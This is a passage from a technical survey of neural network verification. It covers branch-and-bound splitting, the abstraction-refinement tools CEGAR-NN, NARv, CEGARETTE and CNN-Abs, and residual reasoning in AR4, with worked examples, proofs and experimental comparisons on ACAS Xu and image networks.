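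They tested 50 samples per setting, raising the allowed perturbation in increments of 0.001 until the plain bounds failed, and then checked whether splitting could prove that radius. For ReLU networks with 64 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10 images cut into sequences, splitting succeeded for 32 of 50 samples with 8-step sequences and 12 of 50 with 32-step sequences. With 128 neurons, it succeeded for 25 samples with 8 steps and 4 with 32. The gain in proven radius may be as small as 0.001 for each success, because splitting was checked only at the first radius where the plain bounds failed.

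Lin and Hong also handle tanh and the gates of LSTMs (recurrent networks that learn what to keep and what to forget). Smooth functions have no phases, so splitting tightens the relaxation but never makes it exact. For LSTMs, they choose the split point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. Their procedure can prove robustness but cannot decide every query, because the completeness argument for ReLU does not carry over and the procedure stops after a fixed number of splits.

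### Where splitting fails

The size of the tree depends mainly on how far the root bound is from the threshold and how much each split tightens the bound. Suppose the root bound is 10 too high and every split lowers it by 0.5. All paths close at depth 20, and the tree has about a million leaves. If each split lowers the bound by only 0.25, the depth is 40 and the tree has about a trillion leaves. A modestly better root bound or choice of neurons to split can therefore decide whether a query is solvable.

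Many unstable neurons make both quantities worse, because each adds relaxation error to the root bound and each split directly removes the error of one neuron. Shmuel and Katz note that verifiers tighten the bounds again after splits, which may settle other neurons too and so slow the growth of the tree. If each split settled only one neuron, the 1.47 billion subproblems of the largest drone query would fill a complete tree only about 29 splits deep, while the image networks that Zhou and colleagues discuss can have 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons.

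Many queries on such networks remain undecided. Of 200 queries for the image dataset CIFAR-100, at most 168 can be proved. β-CROWN proved 119, clipping raised this to 126, and adding cuts derived from closed branches raised it to 131. For vision transformers, which apply the attention mechanism of language models to images, clipping raised the share of proved queries from 59% to 61%, with an upper limit of 100%. More time helps little in these cases because doubling the time limit adds only one level to a full tree.

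## Verifying a smaller network in place of the original

Before the search starts, network abstraction replaces the original network with one that has fewer neurons and whose output is never below the original's.

In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz build the smaller network by merging neurons of the same layer two at a time. Later papers call their tool CEGAR-NN.

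### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

Merging changes the values that reach the next layer, so the method must determine which direction of change is safe. With the rest of its layer unchanged, a hidden neuron is *inc* if raising its value never lowers the network's output, and *dec* if lowering its value never lowers the output. In the two-neuron example, both neurons are inc because y = a1 + a2. If the output is w = a1 − a2, neuron 1 is inc and neuron 2 is dec.

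In a deeper network, a neuron may raise the output through one outgoing edge and lower it through another. The method replaces such a neuron with copies. Each copy has the original's incoming weights and bias, so it has the same value, but it keeps only some of the outgoing edges. Together the copies send the next layer exactly what the original sent, so the network's output stays the same.

The sorting starts at the output, which is inc, and works backwards. An edge raises the output if it has a positive weight and leads to an inc neuron, or if it has a negative weight and leads to a dec neuron. All other edges lower it. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron with outgoing edges of weight 2 to an inc neuron, 4 to a dec neuron, and −1 to another inc neuron. An inc copy keeps the edge with weight 2, and a dec copy keeps the other two.

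Liu and colleagues never need more than two copies per neuron. Elboher and colleagues also require all outgoing weights of a copy to have the same sign, which gives four types and would split this neuron into three copies. In the worst case, sorting doubles the number of hidden neurons with two types and quadruples it with four, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons would grow to 600 or 1,200.

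### Merging two neurons

Two neurons in the same layer can merge if they have the same type. The new neuron gets its weights as follows:

- Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two old outgoing weights.
- Each incoming weight is the larger of the two old ones for inc neurons, and the smaller for dec neurons.
- The bias follows the same rule as the incoming weights.

For two inc neurons, the larger weights make the merged neuron's value at least as large as either old value. Summing the outgoing weights then has the same effect as keeping both neurons and raising each to the merged value. By the definition of inc, this cannot lower the output.

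This argument only works if the values entering the neuron are never negative. Multiplying a negative value by a larger weight gives a smaller product, so the merged neuron could output less than the neurons it replaces. In the running example, the incoming weights of neuron 1 are (1, 1) and those of neuron 2 are (1, −1), so the merged network would compute 2·ReLU(x1 + x2). At the input (1, −1) this is 0, but the original network outputs 2.

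Later hidden layers always satisfy the condition because their incoming values are ReLU outputs. For the first hidden layer, the verifier can shift the inputs so that every lower limit becomes 0 and adjust the biases to compensate. With x1' = x1 + 1 and x2' = x2 + 1, both inputs lie in [0, 2], and

- z1 = x1' + x2' − 2
- z2 = x1' − x2'.

The merged neuron has incoming weights 1 and 1, bias 0 (the larger of −2 and 0) and outgoing weight 2. Its input is never negative, so the merged network computes

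2·ReLU(x1' + x2') = 2·(x1' + x2'),

which has a maximum of 8 at (2, 2). For the query "can y exceed 2.5?", a verifier returns SAT with a counterexample such as (2, 2). In the old coordinates this is (1, 1), where the original outputs 2, so the counterexample is spurious.

The bound of 8 is worse than the bound of 4 from plain intervals. Merging raised the second neuron's weight on x2' from −1 to 1 and the first neuron's bias from −2 to 0, and both changes increase the output at (2, 2). Merging works much better when the neurons are similar. If the second neuron were ReLU(x1' + 0.9·x2' − 2), the true maximum of y would be 3.8 and the merged network's would be 4.

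### The refinement loop

Elboher and colleagues wrap the merging in a CEGAR loop:

1. Merge neurons to get a smaller network.
2. Run a verifier on the smaller network. If it returns UNSAT, return UNSAT.
3. Otherwise, run the original network on the counterexample. If the output exceeds c, return SAT with that input.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, split one or more merged neurons and go back to step 2.

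Each split lowers the smaller network's output or leaves it unchanged, but never takes it below the original's. The loop always ends if its verifier is complete, because step 1 makes finitely many merges and the loop never adds new ones. In the worst case, the loop undoes every merge and solves the query on the sorted network, which is equivalent to the original.

In the running example, the only possible refinement is to split the merged neuron, which restores the original network. The loop therefore solves two queries where a direct verifier would solve one.

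### Choosing what to merge and what to split

The simplest strategy for step 1 is to merge until no two neurons of the same type are left in any layer. Elboher and colleagues call this abstraction to saturation. It leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer, or 24 for an ACAS Xu network. Their other strategy, indicator-guided abstraction, samples inputs from the box before merging and stops merging as soon as the merged network breaks the rule on one of them, since the network is then certainly too coarse.

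The indicator-guided strategy finds the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights for each pair of neurons, then merges the pair for which this difference is smallest. One of the paper's examples has three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The largest difference is 3 for the first two neurons, 1 for the first and third, and 2 for the last two, so the strategy merges the first and third.

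To choose a split, the method takes each original neuron and the merged neuron that represents it, and multiplies the difference in their values at the spurious counterexample by the largest difference in their incoming weights. It splits off the neuron with the highest product. Suppose all three neurons above have merged into one with weights (4, −1), and the counterexample is (1, 0). The merged neuron's value is 4, and the original values are 1, 4 and 2. The products are 3·3 = 9, 0 and 2·2 = 4, so the method splits off the neuron with weights (1, −2).

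### The first experiments

Elboher and colleagues ran the loop on the ACAS Xu networks with Marabou as the inner verifier and a limit of 20 hours per query. They first compared the two merging strategies and found, contrary to their expectation, that saturation was almost always faster. It needs more rounds of refinement, but Marabou solves the early queries very quickly. With saturation, the final network had 268.8 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the original (including inputs and outputs).

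They then compared the loop, using saturation, with Marabou alone on two sets of queries. The first set covers two rules on each of the 45 networks, and the second covers robustness around 20 inputs per network with δ = 0.1. The median times include only queries that both methods solved.

| | Two rules | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
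| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time, with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average final size with merging | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

On the first set, merging solved 23 more queries and reduced the median time from almost 18 hours to 17 minutes. The final networks were larger on average than the originals but still far smaller than the sorted networks, which can have 1,200 hidden neurons. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the final networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

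On the robustness queries, merging was about 580 times faster than Marabou alone at the median, but it left 95 queries unsolved, compared with 7 for Marabou alone. Saving 15 seconds on each of 805 queries would save about 3.4 hours, much less than the time lost to a single 20-hour timeout. The queries were also relatively easy, because the researchers chose inputs where the best advisory's score was well ahead of the second-best.

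### Replacing neurons with constants

Merging loses a lot of precision when the merged neurons' incoming weights differ widely. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second operation, Freeze, which replaces an inc neuron with its upper bound and a dec neuron with its lower bound. Freeze then folds this constant into the biases of the next layer, which removes the neuron. In one of their examples, the original network outputs 5 at the input (1, 1), compared with 15 after a merge and 7 after a freeze.

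In the running example, freezing neuron 2 at its upper bound of 2 gives y ≤ a1 + 2, which has a maximum of 4. This matches the interval bound and is half the maximum of the merged network. Merging and freezing both give an over-approximation, but a frozen network is valid only inside the box for which the verifier computed the bounds.

The tool, NARv, computes all bounds once on the original network with ReluVal. It then repeatedly picks the neuron with the lowest estimated value, taken as the midpoint of its bounds, and applies whichever operation it estimates will lose less precision. Like indicator-guided abstraction, it stops when a sampled input breaks the rule. After a spurious counterexample, it undoes operations until that input is no longer a counterexample.

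The order in which merges are undone matters because merges in neighbouring layers interact. Suppose neurons p and q feed neurons r and s, and all four are inc. The weights from p to r and from q to s are 1, and the other two are 0. If r and s merge first, the weights from p and q to the merged neuron are both 1, and merging p and q then adds them to give 2. If p and q merge first, the weights to r and s are both 1, and merging r and s keeps the larger, which is 1. NARv therefore records which operations depend on which others, and undoes an operation only after undoing every operation that depends on it.

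*Abstraction and Refinement* compares NARv with both versions of CEGAR-NN on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each δ, with a limit of one hour. All three tools use Marabou as the inner verifier. The table gives the number of queries solved, with the average number of hidden neurons in the final network in brackets. The original networks have 300 hidden neurons.

| δ | NARv | CEGAR-NN, indicator-guided | CEGAR-NN, saturation |
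|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 (271) | 892 (860) | 884 (828) |
| 0.02 | 881 (210) | 815 (882) | 731 (824) |
| 0.03 | 893 (212) | 497 (887) | 368 (784) |
| 0.04 | 886 (229) | 327 (884) | 233 (684) |

NARv reduced the networks by 10% to 30%, while the CEGAR-NN networks ended up two to three times larger than the originals. Liu and colleagues attribute the CEGAR-NN increase partly to the fourfold growth during sorting. These sizes conflict with the average of 104.4 neurons that Elboher and colleagues measured on robustness queries with a larger δ. The different time limits don't explain the gap, since a shorter limit should leave mostly easy queries, which have small final networks.

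Liu and colleagues also tested whether NARv improves on Marabou alone for two image classifiers. One has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and was trained on MNIST, and the other has six layers of 100 and was trained on CIFAR-10. For each δ, they ran 25 queries on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10 hours per query. The table shows the number of queries solved, with the average time in brackets, counting timeouts as 36,000 seconds.

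| Dataset and δ | Marabou alone | NARv with Marabou |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | 25 (60 s) | 25 (100 s) |
| MNIST, 0.03 | 22 (7,085 s) | 25 (972 s) |
| MNIST, 0.04 | 15 (17,063 s) | 25 (2,458 s) |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 7 (28,465 s) | 20 (8,057 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 12 (8,824 s) | 12 (1,582 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.002 | 4 (28,516 s) | 8 (12,545 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.003 | 0 (36,000 s) | 7 (15,242 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.004 | 0 (36,000 s) | 7 (15,201 s) |

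NARv was slower only on the easiest set of queries. It also sped up Planet, another complete verifier, in every setting. The experiments did not include verifiers based on abstract interpretation, so they don't show whether NARv would help the fast bound-propagation tools from the previous section. Liu and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary and leave combining them to future work.

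### Raising the threshold

If merging always adds at least d to the output, the verifier can raise the threshold c by d. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in CEGARETTE, a tool built on CEGAR-NN. The tool computes an upper bound u on the original network's output and a lower bound l' on the merged network's output. If l' is larger than u, merging adds at least d = l' − u for every input, so the original can exceed c only if the merged network exceeds c + d.

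The CEGARETTE example has one input x between 20 and 21 and two hidden neurons, 10x and x, with outgoing weights 3 and 4. The original output y is 34x, which is at most 714, so the query "can y exceed 800?" is UNSAT. The merged network outputs 7·10x = 70x, which is at least 1,400, so every input is a spurious counterexample. CEGAR-NN would then restore the original network and take longer than a direct check. CEGARETTE computes d, the merged network's minimum output minus the original's maximum, as 1,400 − 714 = 686 and raises the threshold to 1,486. The merged output is at most 1,470, so the verifier immediately returns UNSAT.

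In this example, the bound of 714 already proves the original query without any merging. More generally, comparing u with c at the start would decide every query that the higher threshold decides. If u is at most c, the original query is UNSAT and the search can stop. If u is above c, then c + d = l' + (c − u) is below l', so every input in the box is still a counterexample of the merged network and the higher threshold does not help.

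Cohen and colleagues report that CEGARETTE finished 2,674 robustness queries on ACAS Xu and three MNIST networks, while CEGAR-NN finished 1,618. CEGARETTE did worse on one of the MNIST networks, finishing 529 queries to CEGAR-NN's 595. On the ACAS Xu queries, CEGARETTE finished 397 with interval bounds, the same number as CEGAR-NN, but 833 with DeepPoly and 851 with symbolic bounds, which track each neuron as a linear function of the inputs. This fits the explanation that the improvement comes from a good bound on the original network. Cohen and colleagues did not run Marabou alone, so the experiments can't show how much the merging contributes.

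### Cutting connections in convolutional networks

Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the sparse connections of convolutional layers to remove many neurons at once. Their tool, CNN-Abs, computes ranges for the neurons of one layer, deletes their incoming edges and treats them as extra inputs that can take any value in their range. It then removes earlier neurons that no longer have a path to the output, so cutting one neuron's edges can remove many neurons in the layers before it. In a fully connected network, cutting one neuron's edges removes almost nothing, because each earlier neuron still reaches the output through the layer's other neurons.

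The method does not need to sort neurons, because a cut neuron can take any value in its range, high or low. The smaller network can produce every output of the original, and possibly others. In the running example, cutting neuron 2 makes a2 a free input between 0 and 2, so y can reach 4, the same as with Freeze.

CNN-Abs first cuts every neuron in the deepest convolutional or max-pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it. After a spurious counterexample, it restores the neurons it ranks most important. Ostrovsky and colleagues tried five ways to rank neurons, including by distance from the centre of the image and by average value on test images of the same class, and found that the choice made little difference.

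CNN-Abs was tested on 900 robustness queries for three MNIST networks with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons, with a one-hour time limit. It solved 13% more queries than Marabou alone. On the queries that both solved, it took 15.7% less time on average. The improvement came almost entirely from UNSAT queries, including 61 on which Marabou alone timed out. Most of these needed only a small network and few refinements. On SAT queries, CNN-Abs often had to restore the whole network, and the two methods took about the same time.

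### Merging neurons that behave alike

Some methods choose which neurons to merge by comparing their behaviour instead of their weights. In *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) call comparing weights syntactic and comparing values on actual inputs semantic.

DeepAbstract (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) is a semantic method that runs the network on a finite set of inputs and records each neuron's values. It then uses k-means clustering to group neurons with similar values. One neuron from each group replaces the whole group. It keeps its own incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are the sums of the group's outgoing weights.

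The resulting network imitates the original but does not over-approximate it, so its output can be lower or higher than the original's. One option is to deploy the small network instead of the original, so that a proof about the small network covers the network in use. On MNIST networks with six hidden layers, Ashok and colleagues could remove 5.7% of the neurons when each layer had 50 and 61.7% when each had 1,000, while losing at most 1% accuracy. On the largest network, DeepPoly timed out after an hour, but it finished on the reduced version in less than 21 minutes.

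To transfer a proof to the original network, the method widens the DeepPoly bounds by the distance between each neuron and its representative. Ashok and colleagues describe this step as sound, but they measure the distances only on the sampled inputs, which do not limit how far apart the neurons can be elsewhere in the box. Take w = a1 − a2 in the running example and suppose that every sampled input has x2 = 0. The two neurons have equal values on these inputs, so the measured distance is 0. The merged neuron has outgoing weight 1 − 1 = 0, so the reduced network always outputs 0, but the original reaches w = 2 at (1, 1). A valid transfer therefore needs a distance bound that holds across the whole box.

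The transfer also limited how many neurons Ashok and colleagues could merge. On a network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly proved 197 of 200 images robust in 48 minutes. After a 14.7% reduction, the full procedure proved 195 in 36 minutes. After an 18.1% reduction it proved only 63, and after 19.4% it proved none, although DeepPoly still proved 196 images robust for the reduced network.

Chau and colleagues replace a neuron with a linear combination of other neurons, which can remove more neurons than replacing each with a single representative. For example, if one neuron's value is always twice another's, clustering by distance may put them in different groups, but a linear combination can remove the larger neuron without changing the network's output by adding twice its outgoing weights to those of the smaller one. The method works with both syntactic and semantic comparisons, and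 a refinement step balances size against precision.

The verifier CORA merges neurons whose computed ranges over the input box are narrow and close together. It removes them and adds their ranges to the next layer's biases, which become intervals. Suppose that in the running example x1 lies between 0.9 and 1 and x2 between −0.05 and 0.05. Both neurons then have the range [0.85, 1.05]. Removing them gives a range of [1.7, 2.1] for y, which proves that y does not exceed 2.5, and a range of [−0.2, 0.2] for w. Unlike distances on samples, these ranges hold for every input in the box, so the smaller network over-approximates the original. On the full input square, both neurons have the range [0, 2], and removing them would give only the interval bound of 4 on y.

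### When the loop costs more than the original query

If refinement continues until it restores the original network, every earlier query was wasted. The time they add depends on how quickly the queries get harder. If each refinement doubles the verifier's running time, all the queries together take at most twice as long as the last one, but if each adds only 5%, they can take up to 21 times as long. Restoring one neuron at a time is therefore risky, and Ostrovsky and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that gradual refinement is ineffective.

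With CEGAR-NN and NARv, the last query can also be harder than the original query, because the fully refined network still contains the copies from the sorting step. Copies of the same neuron always have the same phase, but a verifier that treats them as unrelated has to determine the phase of each one separately.

SAT queries benefit least from abstraction, because the smaller network can speed up the search only if one of its counterexamples also works on the original. Otherwise the loop keeps refining, since an over-approximation of a SAT query cannot return UNSAT. Cohen and colleagues mention a later method that runs adversarial attacks inside the loop to find real counterexamples sooner.

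The method also helps little on easy queries, because building and checking the smaller network can take longer than verifying the original, as on the MNIST queries with δ = 0.02. Liu and colleagues suggest running a verifier based on abstract interpretation first and using the loop only if that fails.

The basic loop also starts each search from scratch, although the new network may differ from the last one by a single neuron. Residual reasoning, covered in the next section, reuses part of the earlier search.

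## Residual reasoning: carrying results from the smaller network to its refinement

The merge-and-refine loop discards the inner verifier's search after every refinement. On an ACAS Xu network, the loop may start with 24 hidden neurons and have to go back to 1,200. Splitting one neuron per round could then take up to 1,177 queries, each repeating much of the search before it.

Elboher and colleagues proposed residual reasoning in 2022 to avoid repeating work after refinement. The verifier records which branches it ruled out on the smaller network and skips the matching branches on the refined one. A journal version, *On applying residual reasoning within neural network verification* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz), appeared in 2024.

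Let N be the original network, N' the smaller network and N'' the network that results from splitting one merged neuron of N'. For every input x in the box,

N(x) ≤ N''(x) ≤ N'(x).

Any counterexample of N'' is therefore also a counterexample of N', so if the verifier has shown that N' has no counterexample in some set of inputs, N'' has none there either. However, a verifier that splits on neurons records phases rather than sets of inputs. N' and N'' have slightly different neurons, and even a neuron in both can have different phases at the same input. The method has to work out which records still hold for N''.

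### A formula over phases

The record is a formula called Γ (capital gamma). Each ReLU neuron i has a variable r_i, which is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive. Γ is a list of clauses, all of which must hold, and each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". Suppose the verifier finds no counterexample with neuron 1 inactive and neurons 2 and 3 active. The matching clause is

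r1 ∨ ¬r2 ∨ ¬r3,

which requires at least one of the three neurons to be in the other phase.

The verifier applies Γ by unit propagation, a standard step in Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers. If all but one of a clause's terms are false, the remaining term must be true. With the clause above, once the search has fixed neuron 1 as inactive and neuron 2 as active, neuron 3 must be inactive. The verifier sets that phase and skips the subtree in which neuron 3 is active.

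Γ is valid for a query if every counterexample of the query satisfies it. A valid Γ removes only phase combinations that contain no counterexample, so the verifier stays sound. An invalid Γ could remove the only real counterexample and make the verifier wrongly return UNSAT. Soundness therefore depends on which clauses the verifier carries over from N' to N''.

### The example with threshold 14

Elboher and colleagues explain the method on the network N from the first section, whose output must not exceed 14. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden layers, the second with five neurons, v2,1 to v2,5. N' merges v2,1 with v2,2, and v2,4 with v2,5. Splitting the merged neuron v2,1+2 back into v2,1 and v2,2 gives N''. At the input (3, 1), which lies outside this input range, the outputs are in the expected order, with −6 for N, 1 for N'' and 6 for N'.

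Suppose the verifier splits on v2,1+2 while it checks N'. It finds no counterexample in the active branch. In the inactive branch it finds the spurious counterexample (0, 1), where N' outputs 16 and N outputs 9, so the loop refines N' to N''.

The verifier can now start on N'' with one clause already in Γ:

¬r2,1 ∨ ¬r2,2.

No counterexample of N'' has both v2,1 and v2,2 active. If some input x were such a counterexample, it would also be a counterexample of N', because N'(x) is at least N''(x). The first hidden layer is the same in both networks, and in this example v2,1+2 and v2,1 have the same incoming weights, so both compute 3·ReLU(v1,1) − ReLU(v1,3) before their own ReLU. Since v2,1 is active at x, v2,1+2 would be active too. But the verifier has already shown that N' has no counterexample with v2,1+2 active, so x cannot exist.

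When the search on N'' fixes v2,1 as active, it can therefore set v2,2 to inactive without splitting on it.

### Theorem 1 and the proof for inc neurons

The general result, Theorem 1 of the paper, covers queries in the standard form. It assumes that the loop undoes merges in the reverse of the order in which it made them. Let v be a merged neuron of N' that the refinement splits into v1 and v2. If certain guard conditions hold, then:

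- If v is inc and N' has no counterexample with v active, the clause ¬r1 ∨ ¬r2 is valid for N''.
- If v is dec and N' has no counterexample with v inactive, the clause r1 ∨ r2 is valid for N''.

For the inc case, let p_1, …, p_k be the values that arrive from the preceding layer. They are never negative, because they are ReLU outputs or shifted inputs. Let v1 have weights a_i and bias a_0, and let v2 have weights b_i and bias b_0. Merging takes the larger of each pair, so the value that enters the ReLU of v is

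z_v = Σ max(a_i, b_i)·p_i + max(a_0, b_0) ≥ Σ a_i·p_i + a_0 = z_v1,

and z_v ≥ z_v2 follows in the same way. Now suppose x is a counterexample of N'' with v1 and v2 both active. Then z_v1 ≥ 0, so z_v ≥ 0 and v is active in N'. Also N'(x) ≥ N''(x) > c. So x is a counterexample of N' with v active, which contradicts the assumption. For dec neurons, merging takes the smaller weights and all the inequalities turn around.

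If a branch of the smaller network N' with an inc neuron inactive contains no counterexample, that result doesn't carry over to the refinement N''. For example, suppose two neurons of N'' with incoming weights (1, −2) and (−2, 1) merge into one neuron of N' with weights (1, 1). If both incoming values are 1, each original neuron has an input of −1, but the merged neuron has an input of 2. A counterexample of N'' with both original neurons inactive can therefore lie in the active branch of N', so closing the inactive branch of N' does not exclude it.

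This asymmetry is inconvenient because an inactive inc neuron adds nothing to the output, which often makes the inactive branch easier to close. In the branch-and-bound tree for the two-neuron network, the branch with neuron 1 inactive closed at once, while the active branch needed another split.

### The guard conditions

A branch rarely fails because of one neuron alone. By the time it closes, the search has usually fixed the phases of several others, and the failure holds only in combination with them. The theorem therefore requires the two searches to be in matching positions:

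1. The searches on N' and N'' have made the same splits on all neurons in earlier layers and on the other neurons in the layer of v.
2. The split on v in N' matches the splits on v1 and v2 in N''.
3. In later layers, the search has fixed every inc neuron as active and every dec neuron as inactive.

The verifier may write clauses into Γ at any time, but it has to check these conditions before it uses one for unit propagation.

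Earlier layers are identical in N' and N'', so a neuron there has the same phase in both networks at any given input, and matching the splits is enough. In later layers the phases can differ, because splitting v changes the values that reach them. Their inc neurons receive less in N'' than in N', and their dec neurons receive more. An inc neuron active in N'' must therefore also be active in N', but one inactive in N'' may be active in N'.

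A small network shows what would go wrong without the condition on later layers. Let both inputs lie between 1 and 2, and let

- v1 = ReLU(x1) and v2 = ReLU(x2)
- t = ReLU(v1 + v2) and u = ReLU(v1 + v2 − 3)
- y = t + u, with threshold 1.5.

Merging v1 and v2 gives v = ReLU(x1 + x2) with outgoing weights of 2. The input of u is then 2·(x1 + x2) − 3, which is at least 1, so u is always active in the smaller network and the branch "v active, u inactive" fails immediately. In the refined network, however, the input (1, 1) makes v1 and v2 active and u inactive, and y is 2, which exceeds the threshold. Carrying the failed branch over would remove this real counterexample from the search.

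Taken literally, the condition on later layers is very strict. In the example with threshold 14, the merged neuron is in the last hidden layer, so the condition is met automatically. For a merged neuron in the first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, the search would have to fix every neuron in the next five layers before it could use the clause, and by then the clause could save few splits.

The proof requires only that the failed branch fixes no later inc neuron as inactive and no later dec neuron as active, because neurons the branch never split on impose no condition. Elboher and colleagues do not state this weaker condition, but their argument works unchanged with it.

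### A stronger clause from the same inequality

The proof of the inc case uses z_v ≥ z_v1 but does not require v2 to be active, so it permits a stronger clause than the one in Theorem 1. This derivation is not from the paper.

Suppose N' has no counterexample with v active. If N'' had a counterexample x with v1 active, then whatever the phase of v2, z_v ≥ z_v1 ≥ 0, so v would be active in N' and N'(x) > c, a contradiction. The same argument works for v2. Under the same guard conditions, the verifier can therefore add ¬r1 and ¬r2 to Γ as two separate clauses, which makes both neurons inactive from the start. The two clauses exclude three of the four phase combinations of v1 and v2, while the clause in the paper excludes only one. If v is a dec neuron and N' has no counterexample with v inactive, then r1 and r2 both hold.

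The difference grows with the number of neurons in a merge. When a later refinement splits v1 again, the method replaces ¬r1 in the clause with two new terms. Fully refining a merged neuron that stands for eight neurons therefore produces a clause with eight terms. This clause excludes 1 of 256 phase combinations, and unit propagation can use it only after the search has fixed seven of the eight phases. Eight separate one-term clauses would leave only 1 of the 256 combinations, so the search would not need to split on any of these neurons.

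By the same inequality, a clause of this kind may not help in the very next query. If the active branch of an inc neuron v fails with no other phases fixed, every counterexample of N' has v inactive. At those inputs v1 and v2 are inactive too, so all three neurons output 0, N'' gives the same output as N', and splitting v removes no counterexample.

This applies to the example with threshold 14. At (0, 1) the merged neuron v2,1+2 is inactive, so N'' still outputs 16 there and the loop has to refine again. Elboher and colleagues' 2019 selection rule would not have picked this neuron, because its score multiplies by the difference in the neuron's value at the spurious counterexample, and that difference is 0.

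The clause can still save work in later rounds. Splitting v2,4+5 as well gives N, where v2,1 and v2,2 are still never both active in a counterexample. A clause can help immediately if the failed branch also contained other phases, because splitting v may then remove counterexamples elsewhere in the tree.

### AR4: changes to the Reluplex rules

Unlike the basic loop, residual reasoning needs access to the verifier's search. Elboher and colleagues built it into Reluplex, the algorithm at the core of Marabou, and called the result AR4 (Abstraction-Refinement with Residual Reasoning for Reluplex).

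Reluplex keeps a set of linear equations, a list of the ReLU constraints, and a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value for every variable. Its ReluSplit rule guesses a neuron's phase by setting the upper bound of the neuron's input to 0 (inactive) or the lower bound to 0 (active). The Failure rule closes a branch when some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. The Success rule returns SAT when the current values satisfy every bound and every ReLU constraint.

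AR4 adds three records:

- Γ contains the clauses from failed branches.
- Γ_A lists the merges as triples (v, v1, v2), in the order in which the verifier made them.
- Γ_B contains the splits of the current branch in negated form. Fixing neuron i as inactive adds r_i, and fixing it as active adds ¬r_i.

Γ_B stores the negations, so it is already the clause that excludes the current branch. When Failure closes the branch, AR4 adds Γ_B to Γ.

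Two new rules, Prune1 and Prune2, use the theorem. Prune1 applies when Γ_A contains a triple (v, v1, v2) with v inc, the guard conditions hold, and the input of v1 has a lower bound of 0, which means that v1 is active. It sets the upper bound on the input of v2 to 0, making v2 inactive, and adds this phase to Γ_B. For dec neurons, Prune2 makes v2 active if v1 is inactive.

AR4 first merges neurons until no more merges are possible. It then searches as Reluplex does, trying both Prune rules after every split and every failed branch. If Success finds a counterexample, the RealSuccess rule evaluates the original network on it. If the counterexample is spurious, AR4 undoes the latest merge by deleting the last triple from Γ_A. It then empties Γ_B, renames the variables in Γ to match the new neurons, and begins the next search.

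Undoing merges in a fixed order loses some of the guidance in the earlier loop, which used the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split. The published rules don't include such a choice, and the experiments don't measure the effect of leaving it out.

### The experiment on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues compared AR4 with CEGAR-NN, their 2019 tool, which runs the loop without residual reasoning. They checked 4 safety rules and 20 robustness queries on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 1,080 queries in all. Each run had one processor core and a two-hour limit. They counted two runs that finished within five seconds of each other as a tie.

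| | AR4, robustness | CEGAR-NN, robustness | AR4, safety | CEGAR-NN, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 95 of 900 | 116 of 900 | 7 of 180 | 9 of 180 |
| Queries where this tool was faster | 160 | 95 | 28 | 24 |
| Queries only this tool solved | 26 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Average tree states visited | 6.078 | 7.65 | 3.569 | 4.98 |
| Average time in the added code | 91.5 s | – | 36.5 s | – |

Over both sets, AR4 solved 978 queries and timed out on 102, while CEGAR-NN solved 955 and timed out on 125. AR4 therefore solved 2.4% more queries. Both tools timed out on 97 queries. AR4 was faster by more than five seconds on 188 queries and CEGAR-NN on 119. On more than two-thirds of the queries, neither was faster by more than five seconds.

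AR4 visited 5.634 tree states per query on average, 21.5% fewer than CEGAR-NN's 7.178. The trees are so small that this is a reduction of only about one and a half states. The averages appear to cover only the queries that each tool finished, because on that assumption they match the separate figures. They therefore compare slightly different sets. AR4's set includes 28 queries that CEGAR-NN did not finish, so the comparison may understate what pruning saved.

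Filling and checking the records took 82 seconds per query on average, out of a total of 885 seconds. Elboher and colleagues call this overhead significant and plan to reduce it with watched literals, a SAT-solver technique that rechecks a clause only when one of two selected terms becomes false.

### What the experiment leaves untested

The comparison does not include running Marabou directly on the original networks. This matters most for the robustness queries, which account for nearly all of AR4's advantage. In the 2019 experiments, Marabou alone solved 893 of 900 such queries with a limit of 20 hours, while AR4 solved 805 of its 900 within two hours. The two sets of queries may differ, but these figures give no reason to think that AR4 would beat a direct check on such queries.

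Elboher and colleagues say CEGAR-NN was the only tool of its type available for comparison at the time. NARv appeared the same year, and *Abstraction and Refinement* reports that it was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than CEGAR-NN. These ratios can't be compared with AR4's results because the queries differ, and neither paper tests NARv against AR4. Still, NARv's much larger gain over the same baseline suggests that a better choice of what to abstract matters more than reusing failed branches.

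ACAS Xu networks are also small. Larger networks have more merges to undo, so the loop would waste more work without residual reasoning. But each merged neuron would also represent more original neurons, which makes the paper's clauses longer and weaker, and the condition on later layers would cover more neurons. The experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger.

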